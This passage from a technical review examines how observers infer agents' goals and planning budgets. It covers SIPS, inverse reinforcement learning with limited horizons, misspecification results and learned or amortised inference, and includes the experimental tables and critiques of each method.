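2. It extends each of these into a set of states by adding their unexplored neighbours, and repeats this until it has looked b steps ahead. It keeps a separate set for each first action.
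3. It uses a heuristic to estimate the value of the states at the edge of each set.
4. It gives each first action the highest of the estimates in its set.
5. It makes a Boltzmann choice among the first actions, with β at 1.

The observer adds one more ring of states to raise the budget from b to b + 1. The rings stay small in a maze's corridors but would grow in an open space. Each step would then take longer than the last, which the strict definition doesn't allow, but the observer would still never have to repeat a search.

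The heuristic is a weighted average of the rewards at the exits:

V(s) = Σ Rᵢ exp(−dᵢRᵢ) / Σ exp(−dᵢRᵢ)

where dᵢ is the Manhattan distance to exit i. Suppose an agent is midway between an exit worth 1 and an exit worth 2, each five squares away. With a budget of one, it compares a state worth 1.00 on one side with a state worth 1.12 on the other, so it moves toward the better exit with probability 0.53. With a budget of five, its search reaches both exits and the probability rises to 0.73. In this model, an agent with a small budget moves almost at random until it is near an exit.

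### Mazes, colours and chess

In the maze experiment, Jacob and colleagues generated five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, then tried to infer the budgets and the exit rewards from the agents' movements. Their latent budget model predicted 44 per cent of the actions in states it had not seen. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent, a model that assumed a budget of 20 for every agent predicted 16 per cent, and one that assumed no search at all predicted 5 per cent. The latent budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's reliability parameter was about the same for all five agents, so it did not show that some planned further than others.

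The agents used the same search and heuristic that the observer assumed, so the experiment shows that an observer with the right model can recover the budgets. It does not show whether real agents plan in this way. The alternatives were also weak, as all three did worse than guessing among four directions, which would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model counts only the reward at the exit the agent finally reaches and does not penalise distance. If the agent can turn back, every first step can still lead to the best exit, so the model does not favour any of them.

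The other two experiments used data from people. In the first, a speaker and a listener both see three colours, and the speaker describes one of them so that the listener can pick it out. The dataset has 46,994 rounds from 948 games. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A speaker who does no such reasoning calls a purple patch purple, but one who considers how the listener will interpret the word might call it blue if another patch is more obviously purple. The observer's task, inferring which colour the speaker meant, is a kind of goal inference.

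In the chess experiment, the observer predicts a player's next move. The simulated player uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on the promising ones. The budget is the number of positions it evaluates. Jacob and colleagues compared this approach with an existing method that varies how strongly the search favours the moves people usually play.

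They fitted separate budgets to groups of players or games. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Grouped by | Latent budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Players' skill | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colours | Difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Chess | Player's rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |
| Chess | Opponent's rating | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Chess | Time limit | 44.15 | 43.61 |

These differences are small. In the colour game, a model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3, so inferring a budget for each level of difficulty made the predictions slightly worse. In chess, an advantage of 0.4 percentage points equals about 48 of the 12,040 test moves.

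In the colour game, the model described the weakest players as purely literal speakers and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty, the model inferred reasoning about the listener only in the hardest ones. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. The alternative model's parameter showed a similar but weaker trend. Jacob and colleagues say the inferred budgets correlate with skill, but they show this as a trend across groups and give no correlation coefficient.

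These results support using the budget as a measure of how much someone thinks. They are weaker evidence that inferring the budget helps an observer identify goals. The chess model assumes the goal is known. In the colour game, the observer had to infer what a person meant, but the largest improvement over the Boltzmann model was 0.1 percentage points.

### Short horizons that save computation or data

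Several methods for inferring rewards also limit how far ahead the agent looks, but for the observer's convenience. MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, use a receding horizon, so the planner looks the same fixed number of steps ahead from each new position. With the shortest horizon, the observer only learns to copy the demonstrated actions, while with the longest it infers what the demonstrator wants and plans the whole route. A small horizon greatly reduced the computation needed for planning, and the method still handled new situations better than imitation did.

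*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) applied the idea to simulated robots and measured how the horizon affects the result. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop for 1,000 steps. With a horizon of 5, the algorithm learned quickly but stopped improving at a score of about 1,100. With a horizon of 20 it reached 3,072, and with a horizon of 100 it reached 3,083 but needed ten times as much simulated experience. The researchers chose these horizons and did not present them as estimates of how far the demonstrator looked ahead.

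A short horizon can also help when data are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much worse a learned policy can be than the demonstrator's. They express the horizon as a discount rate, where a lower rate means a shorter effective horizon. Let γ₀ be the demonstrator's rate, γ the observer's, N the number of observed actions and M the highest possible reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

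loss ≤ [2M / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N] + M(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at the observer's rate. The first term is the error from estimating rewards with limited data. It grows with γ, partly because a longer horizon allows more policies and so makes it easier to overfit. The second is the cost of planning less far than the demonstrator, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² a hundred times smaller, and this can easily be worth some loss of foresight.

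The horizon that gives the best predictions depends on how much data the observer has. An observer that chooses this horizon using ten demonstrations may choose a short one even if the demonstrator planned far ahead.

### Cut-offs, discounts and heuristics

A hard cut-off gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon, while a discount reduces the weight of distant rewards but never to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no exponential discount can reproduce a cut-off. In the puzzle, an agent that looks four steps ahead will take the red gem however valuable the blue one is. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.5, each step halves a reward's weight. The blue gem is five steps farther away than the red, so this agent will go for it if it is worth more than 2⁵, or 32, times as much. An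 observer could tell the two agents apart by raising the blue gem's value above that.

Hyperbolic discounting is a form of impatience that can make people abandon their plans. Under it, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k at 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

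Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences from agents of this kind. One agent sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This naive agent did not foresee how tempting the shop would be up close. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The observer infers the agent's preferences together with its impatience, reliability, beliefs and whether it is naive or sophisticated. When an agent chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three, the observer still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. A model that did not allow for inconsistent agents concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts.

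Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people evidence that the agent liked the café, then asked them to explain the two routes. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the first agent had given in to temptation and the second had avoided it. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a workshop paper from the same year, extended the approach to greedy and myopic planners and to agents that estimate the results of their plans by random simulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*.

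A search budget differs from a cut-off or a discount when a heuristic guides the agent beyond the states it has searched, as in SIPS. Suppose a person in a long corridor walks 30 steps to a shop without turning round. With a hard cut-off of five steps, the person would have no reason to prefer either direction for the first 25 steps, and the chance of walking straight there would be one in 2²⁵, or about one in 34 million. The observer would have to conclude that the person looked much farther ahead. But someone who knows roughly where the shop is can walk toward it with little planning. An inferred budget is therefore a closer measure of how much the agent planned, because the horizon inferred under a hard cut-off partly reflects how far away the goal was.

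However, a good heuristic makes the budget harder to infer. In the corridor, agents with budgets of 1 and 100 both walk straight to the shop. The same problem arises in the model that Kim and colleagues use, which adds up rewards over a limited number of steps and uses a learned estimate, called a critic, for later rewards. They show that if the critic were exact, an action's expected advantage would be the same at every depth. The observer can learn about the budget only where the heuristic is wrong, as it is at door B1.

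### Choosing what to observe

Changing the puzzle revealed the preference of the agent with two keys. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, search for such changes systematically. They simulated agents that look one, two or three steps ahead in a tree of hidden rewards. An agent pays to uncover rewards and then chooses a path. For each tree, they calculated the expected reduction in an observer's uncertainty about how many steps ahead the agent looks, given its behaviour.

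In a tree two levels deep, agents behaved the same way whichever of the three horizons they had. The observer therefore identified the horizon a third of the time, no better than guessing, and more data would not have helped. In a tree six levels deep, it identified the horizon 72 per cent of the time.

Agents can also differ in how much they remember. Dubey and colleagues tested six combinations of horizon and memory. The observer identified the right combination 88 per cent of the time in a tree five levels deep and 17 per cent in the shallowest tree, which is again the rate for guessing. *More Than Irrational* (2025) argues that work on limited inference budgets has mostly neglected memory, and models memory directly.

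Watching several agents can serve the same purpose as changing the environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount rates, such as doctors who take patients off ventilators and differ in how much they care about immediate changes. If the observer does not know the rates, more reward functions fit the behaviour. If it assumes the wrong rates, it may find no reward function that fits, or only one, which reproduces the behaviour perfectly but is wrong. With more than two experts, only a small set of discount rates usually fitted everyone's behaviour, which made it possible to identify both the rates and the rewards.

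This works because Yao and colleagues assume that all the experts want the same thing, just as the example with two keys works because the observer considers only four kinds of agent. Without an assumption of this kind, Armstrong and Mindermann's general result still applies, and an observer cannot determine both the agent's goal and how far it plans from behaviour alone.

Even one person's planning horizon may change from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues infer a single reward function for each person but let the planning depth depend on the situation. They used data from 52 people guiding a pedestrian across simulated roads and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a person's next action in episodes not used to fit it.

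| Model | Crossing roads | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of horizons, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of horizons that depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the horizon vary improved the predictions in both tasks, although a model that simply imitated people predicted their actions even better. The inferred depths are harder to interpret. Near a car, the model inferred shallower planning when people were crossing the road and deeper planning when they were driving. In the driving task, the size of this change was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model on the same data. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by putting the same people under time pressure, which should shorten their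 planning.

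## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong planner

One reviewer called the 2020 benchmark circular because the non-optimal agents shared SIPS's planning model. This reviewer suggested that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues test an observer that assumed breadth-first search on an agent that used depth-first search, and expected very different conclusions if the mismatch was strong. Two other reviewers asked for similar tests, and one of them thought it unrealistic to assume that an observer knows how a human plans.

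Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replied with tests in two domains. SIPS kept its usual settings while the agents planned in other ways. The table gives the share of trajectories in which SIPS ranked the true goal first when the trajectory was three quarters complete. A random guess would be right a third of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and a fifth of the time in Block Words.

| Agent | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
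|---|---|---|
| Same model and settings as SIPS | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Optimal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Boltzmann-rational, α = 50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Smaller search budgets (q = 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Poorer heuristic | Not tested | 0.43 |

The five people were volunteers at MIT who each worked through 15 problems in each domain by choosing moves from a list. SIPS did nearly as well on their trajectories as on optimal ones, which is encouraging because its settings were not fitted to human data. But one reviewer asked whether the volunteers had made mistakes and backtracked, or had found the problems easy enough to solve almost optimally. If they mostly planned well, their trajectories are weak evidence about how SIPS handles human mistakes. The researchers tested only SIPS on this data, so a Boltzmann observer might have done just as well.

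Even with an α of 50, a Boltzmann agent with a discount rate of 0.9 that is 20 steps from a gem is only about twice as likely to step toward it as to wait. This may be why SIPS did worse on Boltzmann agents in the mazes, where trajectories are long.

### Wrong assumptions and erratic agents

When SIPS does badly on an unfamiliar agent, it may have assumed the wrong planner, or the agent may behave too erratically for any observer to do well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' supplement helps separate these explanations because it also reports how SIPS did when it assumed the agent's real settings.

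| Agent | Domain | SIPS assumes its usual settings | SIPS assumes the agent's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget of 19 states (r = 1) | Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average budget of 8 states (q = 0.8) | Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Average budget of 8 states (q = 0.8) | Block Words | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Poorer heuristic | Block Words | 0.43 | 0.37 |

In the supplement's maze experiments, SIPS did as well on agents with q at 0.8 as on its usual agents once it assumed the right budgets. Most of the loss on these agents therefore came from the mismatch between assumed and actual budgets, although the paper gives them as an example of behaviour too random to interpret.

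The poorer heuristic only counts how many parts of the goal remain unfinished. When agents used it, SIPS was no more accurate if it assumed the correct heuristic, so its errors here came from the agents' erratic behaviour. When agents used the better heuristic, SIPS's accuracy was 0.77 if it assumed that heuristic and 0.33 if it assumed the poorer one. In this domain, it was safer to overestimate the agent's heuristic than to underestimate it.

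Smaller differences may be due to chance. The scores are consistent with 30 trajectories per test, so each trajectory would be worth about three percentage points. The supplement gives four scores for the usual settings in Block Words, ranging from 0.77 to 0.87. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that accuracy can improve when an agent plans better than SIPS assumes. Their main table supports this with a rise from 0.73 to 0.90 for agents with a better maze heuristic, but the supplement gives 0.83 and 0.80 for the same two cases.

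### Datasets from one kind of planner

The circularity problem extends beyond SIPS. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) that the standard goal-recognition datasets all come from planners that search forward with a heuristic. A real agent might reach the same goal by a different route, and these datasets do not test whether a recogniser would still identify the goal.

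To test this, the researchers used SymK, a planner that can return several good plans for one goal. They generated five plans for each goal, deleted some actions at random, and ran a leading landmark-based recogniser on the remaining actions. In one block-stacking problem with four candidate goals and half the actions missing, the recogniser identified the right goal from only one of the five plans.

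They then measured how often the recogniser's chosen goals were correct, giving it credit only if it succeeded on enough of the five versions.

| Share of actions observed | At least one version right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 13 |
| 50% | 90 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

Part of the fall from the middle column to the last is arithmetic, because a recogniser that was right 80 per cent of the time, independently on each version, would get all five right only 33 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows that success on one plan does not guarantee success on another, but it does not measure how much of the failure comes from planner bias.

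Abdelwahed and colleagues also compare accuracy on the old and new datasets. On the old dataset, the recogniser scored 85 per cent with a tenth of the actions and 95 per cent with half. On the new one, it scored between 76 and 95 per cent with a tenth of the actions and between 91 and 99 per cent with half, depending on how many versions it had to get right. The old scores fall within these ranges. This accuracy measure is also generous, because it counts every wrong goal the recogniser rejects as correct. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that picks a single wrong goal still scores 90 per cent.

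Published accuracy figures are therefore best read as results for the plans that a particular planner produces, including those for the 2020 benchmark, where A* generated the optimal trajectories. PRP is somewhat less sensitive to the choice of optimal plan than a landmark recogniser, since an optimal plan adds no extra cost under the true goal whichever route it takes, but the route still affects how quickly the other goals become unlikely. A dataset with several good plans would not show how any recogniser handles bad ones.

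### Why the simplest explanation does not help

More varied data would make the tests fairer, but an observer still could not use it to determine which planner to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal under some planner. Their main argument is that an observer cannot discard the absurd planners by preferring the simplest explanation, even though most of the planners are absurd.

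Let π be the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit it perfectly:

1. The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
2. The agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for every action in π and 0 for every other action.
3. The agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is −1 for every action in π and 0 for every other action.

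Under the second explanation, the agent in the puzzle opened B1 because it wanted to open B1.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose a planner p and a reward R really do explain the behaviour. Running p on R produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations above. So, for a small constant c,

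complexity of each explanation above ≤ complexity of (p, R) + c

This holds for every pair that fits the behaviour, including the simplest, so the three explanations are always among the simplest. The result requires a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can.

The observer cannot even use simplicity to tell whether the agent likes or dislikes something. If the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what the reward recommends, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. For example, an agent that wants the blue gem and plans short-sightedly behaves the same as one that hates the blue gem but short-sightedly pursues it.

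Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than these. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Since people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The methods for inferring goals make such assumptions explicitly.

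| Method | What it assumes about the planner |
|---|---|
| Full policy computation | Better actions are more probable, and the agent knows which are better |
| PRP | Plans that cost less are more probable, and every goal stays within reach |
| SIPS | The agent searches toward its goal with a heuristic the observer knows, then follows its plan |
| Inferring budgets | The agent uses one of a few planners |

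Each of these excludes the agent that hates the blue gem. A short list of candidate goals also excludes invented goals, such as wanting to open B1.

### Which mistakes an observer can afford

The observer's assumption about the planner will usually be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer the right reward.

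They define a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes a model f, while the agent really follows g. If the agent's true reward is R₂, the observer settles on some reward R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). Skalse and Abate treat two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The model f is robust to g if four conditions hold:

- R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂).
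- Rewards that produce the same policy under f are always equivalent.
- f can produce every policy that g can.
- f and g are different models.

Now fix the transition rule and the discount rate, and let b be a model in which an agent with reward R makes Boltzmann choices with reliability β = ψ(R), where ψ can be any function with positive values. The theorem is:

**b is robust to g if and only if g is another model of this form, with a different ψ.**

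By this standard, the observer can therefore safely assume the wrong β, even if the true β depends on the agent's goal, but no other mistake is safe.

A weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A Boltzmann observer meets this standard for any agent that takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often, while an observer that assumes the agent is perfectly optimal meets it only if the agent makes no errors. A short-sighted agent may not take the best actions most often. In the larger maze from the earlier calculation, an agent that wants the blue gem opens B1 70 per cent of the time, so a Boltzmann observer with unlimited data would wrongly conclude that opening B1 was the agent's best action.

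β matters again when the observer has seen only a few actions, as is usually the case when inferring a goal. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, when demonstrations were scarce, its method worked best if it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. Assuming a low β at least keeps the observer from committing to a goal too early.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can be. It uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. If the observer has the discount rate or the transition rule even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be about 0.5. A tiny error about the agent's policy can make it almost 1. For example, two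 agents with opposite preferences behave almost identically if those preferences are so weak that both agents act nearly at random. A small error is then enough for the observer to mistake one agent for the other.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a short list of goals may not include any that are so easy to confuse. The 2022 paper gives one exception, in which each reward function rewards a single transition. The discount rate then has no effect on which policies are optimal, so the result about discounting does not apply. A gem that gives a reward on arrival is close to this case. But the exception applies to unlimited data, and after a few steps a discounting observer can still favour the nearer gem.

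Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a model very close to the truth can lead to a large error, at least when actions are continuous. However, their construction alters the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which they think is unlikely in practice. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they prove that

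expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

where c measures how sharply the probability of the agent's actions depends on its reward. Under this assumption, a more accurate model of the agent guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using both simulated biases and human data, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

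The disagreement is mainly about how often the assumption holds. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues do not show whether it is typical, and that their proof requires a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. An agent that looks only four steps ahead violates the assumption, because its behaviour stays the same however valuable the blue gem becomes.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case much like door B1. An observer that is wrong about which options a person had may judge the chosen option to be the worst one for the person's true goal, and so update strongly toward the opposite goal. Opening B1 is the worst action for an agent that wants blue, and an observer using full policies raises its probability for red from 50 to 84 per cent. It would have done better to ignore the action. *Human irrationality* (2021) also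 finds in its tests that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational can be worse than keeping the prior.

The same paper finds that an irrational agent, if modelled correctly, can reveal more about what it wants than a rational one. In its example, a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever reward it prefers, so the observer learns nothing about its preference. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it prefers, which shows the observer which one that is.

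### Learning the planner from data

An observer could try to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a neural network that imitates value iteration. They still had to make some assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the agent wants in some of those tasks, or that the agent is close to optimal.

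If the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, it first trains the network to reproduce the agent's behaviour in those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and searches for rewards that explain the agent's behaviour in the other tasks. If it knows none of the rewards, it first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The experiment used 12 simulated agents in small mazes. Six chose their actions without noise. One of these was optimal, and the other five were short-sighted, too confident, too cautious, or impatient in one of two ways. The remaining six agents were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

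| Method | All 12 agents | Six agents without noise | Noisy version of the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 82.8 to 88.0 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 70.7 to 77.1 | 90.7 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 81.0 to 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Learned, starts near optimal | 86.4 | 82.6 to 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 71.9 | 87.5 to 98.9 | 8.7 |

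Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the exact planner beat both successful learning methods on all six agents without noise, even though it wrongly assumed that five of them were optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. With noisy agents, however, the same exact planner sometimes failed almost completely. The comparison did not include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which might have done well on agents with and without noise.

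Among the agents without noise, the exact planner did worst on the short-sighted one. This may be partly because a short-sighted agent ignores distant rewards, so its behaviour contains no information about them.

The version with no near-optimal start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the optimal agents' rewards the same, this version predicted 72 per cent of the agents' actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Yet the rewards inferred by the version with no near-optimal start were worth 2.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 88.5 per cent for the other version. A researcher who judged the two by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about the agents' rewards.

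People may also change how they act as they learn, which breaks the assumption of a fixed planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models an agent whose estimates of its rewards can start out wrong but improve, so that the average error shrinks toward zero over time. An observer using this model can attribute an early mistake to inexperience. The paper notes that Boltzmann choice, by contrast, is not itself a model of learning or exploration.

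### Recovering from a wrong inference

After seeing the agent open B1, an observer that assumes short-sighted planning and rare slips assigns blue a probability of 97 per cent, while one that uses full policies assigns it 16 per cent. Either observer could be wrong about the planner, so it matters whether it can correct the mistake by watching the agent's next actions.

Suppose the agent really is short-sighted and wants blue. It steps through B1 and faces B2 without a key. The observer with full policies treats every action at the junction as worthless to an agent that wants blue, so it gives each of the two available moves a probability of 0.5 under that goal. Under red, stepping through B1 had a probability of 0.32, so the probability of blue rises only from 16 to 23 per cent. The agent then has to turn back, which gives the observer no evidence about the goal. The observer's belief has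 almost stopped changing, so it continues to favour red.

Now suppose the agent wanted red and opened B1 by accident. It then walks toward the red gem, but the observer that assumes short-sighted planning expects an agent that wants blue to go through B1. With a 5 per cent chance of a slip at each step, each step toward red divides the odds of blue against red by 19. The probability of blue falls from 97 to 65 per cent after one step and to 9 per cent after two.

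This observer was more confident in the wrong goal but corrected itself quickly. SIPS can also correct itself quickly, but only if some particles for the red goal survive or rejuvenation restores them. If SIPS instead assumes that the agent plans with an uninformative heuristic, its beliefs barely change.

For PRP, the dangerous error is treating a failed plan as proof that the agent had another goal. The benchmark formula makes this error at door B1, and the error is permanent.

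An observer could hedge by giving both kinds of planner equal prior probability. The probability of opening B1 is then about 0.38 if the agent wants the blue gem and 0.15 if it wants the red one. After seeing the agent open B1, the observer thinks it 71 per cent likely that the agent wants the blue gem and 68 per cent likely that it is short-sighted. A robot with those beliefs would have good reason to offer a spare key, or ask which gem the agent wants, before clearing the way to either one.

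## Learned policies and language models in place of a planner

An observer can also get its likelihoods from a neural network that has learned how agents with each goal behave. Training the network can take hours, but afterwards the observer can get the probability of an action from a single query, without running a planner. This is full policy computation with the computation done during training. Unlike a table, a network can also return probabilities for goals and situations absent from its training data, but these are not guaranteed to be accurate.

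### Learning how agents behave

Amado and colleagues' program learned the value of each action for each goal by trial and error. They acknowledge that this takes even more computation than running a planner for each goal, but they think it is worthwhile because the program does it only once, before recognition begins. Learning by trial and error also means that an expert doesn't have to write down the rules of the environment.

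If training continues until the values converge, they match those from value iteration, and the observer gives the same wrong answer at door B1. Suppose instead that training stops early, when the program has learned the three-step route to the red gem but has not yet found the eight-step route to the blue one. Every action is then worth zero to an agent that wants blue, so the observer expects that agent to open B1 with probability 0.33, compared with 0.29 for an agent that wants red. The observer therefore gives blue a probability of 54 per cent. Most people would agree that blue is more likely, but the observer favours blue only because it has not yet learned that opening B1 is a mistake.

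*GRAIL* (2026) points out that recognisers based on planning and those based on reinforcement learning both assume that the agent behaves as the planner or the learned policy would. Its method learns a policy for each goal by imitation, so the likelihood includes the agent's habitual mistakes.

In the puzzle, imitation could work well. Suppose the observer has records of 100 agents that wanted blue and 100 that wanted red, and that five of the first group and none of the second opened B1. If the observer adds one to every count, so that no action has a probability of zero, it gives blue a probability of 86 per cent when another agent opens B1. But the observer needs records of many agents and must know what each one wanted. With only 20 agents in each group and the same 5 per cent rate of mistakes, there is a 36 per cent chance that no agent that wanted blue opened B1. The records would then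 favour neither gem.

### One network for seven million hypotheses

Amado and colleagues' program has to learn each goal separately. The branch-and-bound method in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (2026) instead trains one network that takes the candidate goal as an input. The observer uses this network to work out which agents are on the same team and what each team is trying to build.

Four agents work in two teams of two. Each team has its own workspace with seven blocks, and its goal is a tower of two, three or four blocks in a particular order, which allows 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 goals. There are six ways to divide the agents between the workspaces, so the number of complete hypotheses is

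6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784

To score an action, the observer gives the network the current state, the agent's identity, a candidate team, a candidate goal and what the agent's supposed teammates have just done. The network returns the probability of the action, and the observer adds up the log probabilities over time. One team's score does not depend on the other team's goal, so the score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of two team scores. The observer can therefore rank all seven million hypotheses using 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores.

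Branch-and-bound reduces the work further. For each division of the agents into two teams, the highest possible total is the sum of the two teams' best scores. If that total is too low for the top ten, the observer skips the whole division.

At the final step of the tests, the method constructed ten complete hypotheses instead of seven million. Over the whole trajectory, though, it ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster than exhaustive search, because it still had to update at least half of the team scores.

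The observer needed an average of 1.6 steps to identify the teams and 6.4 to identify the goals as well. The trajectories lasted an average of seven steps, so a helper would have learned what the agents were building when they had almost finished. The test used only five trajectories at each noise level. They also appear to be runs of the same trained policy with some random actions mixed in, which would make the test circular in the same way as the 2020 benchmark.

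The network completed both towers in 98 per cent of its own attempts, so it is a good model of a competent builder. Its training included no five-block towers, and its input can represent at most seven blocks. Training a policy to succeed also gives it few examples of what happens after a serious mistake. In the puzzle, a network trained to reach the blue gem would rarely open B1 during training, so its predictions of what the agent does after opening B1 would be among its least reliable.

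The scoring rule penalizes hypotheses less than the benchmark formula for plan recognition as planning does. It gives an action that should be impossible under a hypothesis a probability of one in ten billion instead of zero. A goal that the team has not achieved by the end becomes about 7.4 times less likely but remains a candidate.

### Learning the posterior directly

The networks described so far replace the planner, but the observer still applies Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to output the posterior directly, an approach known as amortised inference.

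In their main example, a robot car approaches an intersection and has to infer whether an oncoming driver will turn left or go straight. Each driver's best route depends on the other's, so the researchers treat the encounter as a game. They predict what a driver with a given goal would do by computing a Nash equilibrium, a pair of routes in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. A particle filter would have to solve many of these games while the car was moving.

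The network learns from recorded encounters that do not include the drivers' goals:

1. An encoder turns the cars' recent movements into a probability distribution over a set of hidden variables.
2. A decoder turns a sample from that distribution into a possible goal.
3. A game solver works out how the cars would move if the driver had that goal.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make these movements match the recorded ones, while keeping the distribution from becoming narrower than the evidence justifies.

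The game solver is needed only for training, which took around 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer. On the road, the encoder and decoder produce 1,000 samples from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds. If solving the games on the road took a second per inference, the method would make up its training time after about 50,000 inferences. For a car, though, the delay matters more than the total computation, since an answer that comes a second late may be useless.

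Jain and colleagues compared this approach with maximum likelihood, which looks for the single goal that best fits the observations and ignores the prior. The table shows how often the robot collided with a driver who turned left, in simulations where either the driver or the robot reached the intersection first. A collision here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the driver's goal.

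| How the robot chose its route | Driver arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Planned for the most probable goal | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Planned for the maximum-likelihood goal | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Planned for a goal drawn from the prior | 17.8% | 7.6% |

Maximum likelihood did little better than making no inference. Until the driver begins to turn, many goals explain the driver's approach equally well, so the method picks one more or less arbitrarily and the robot commits to it.

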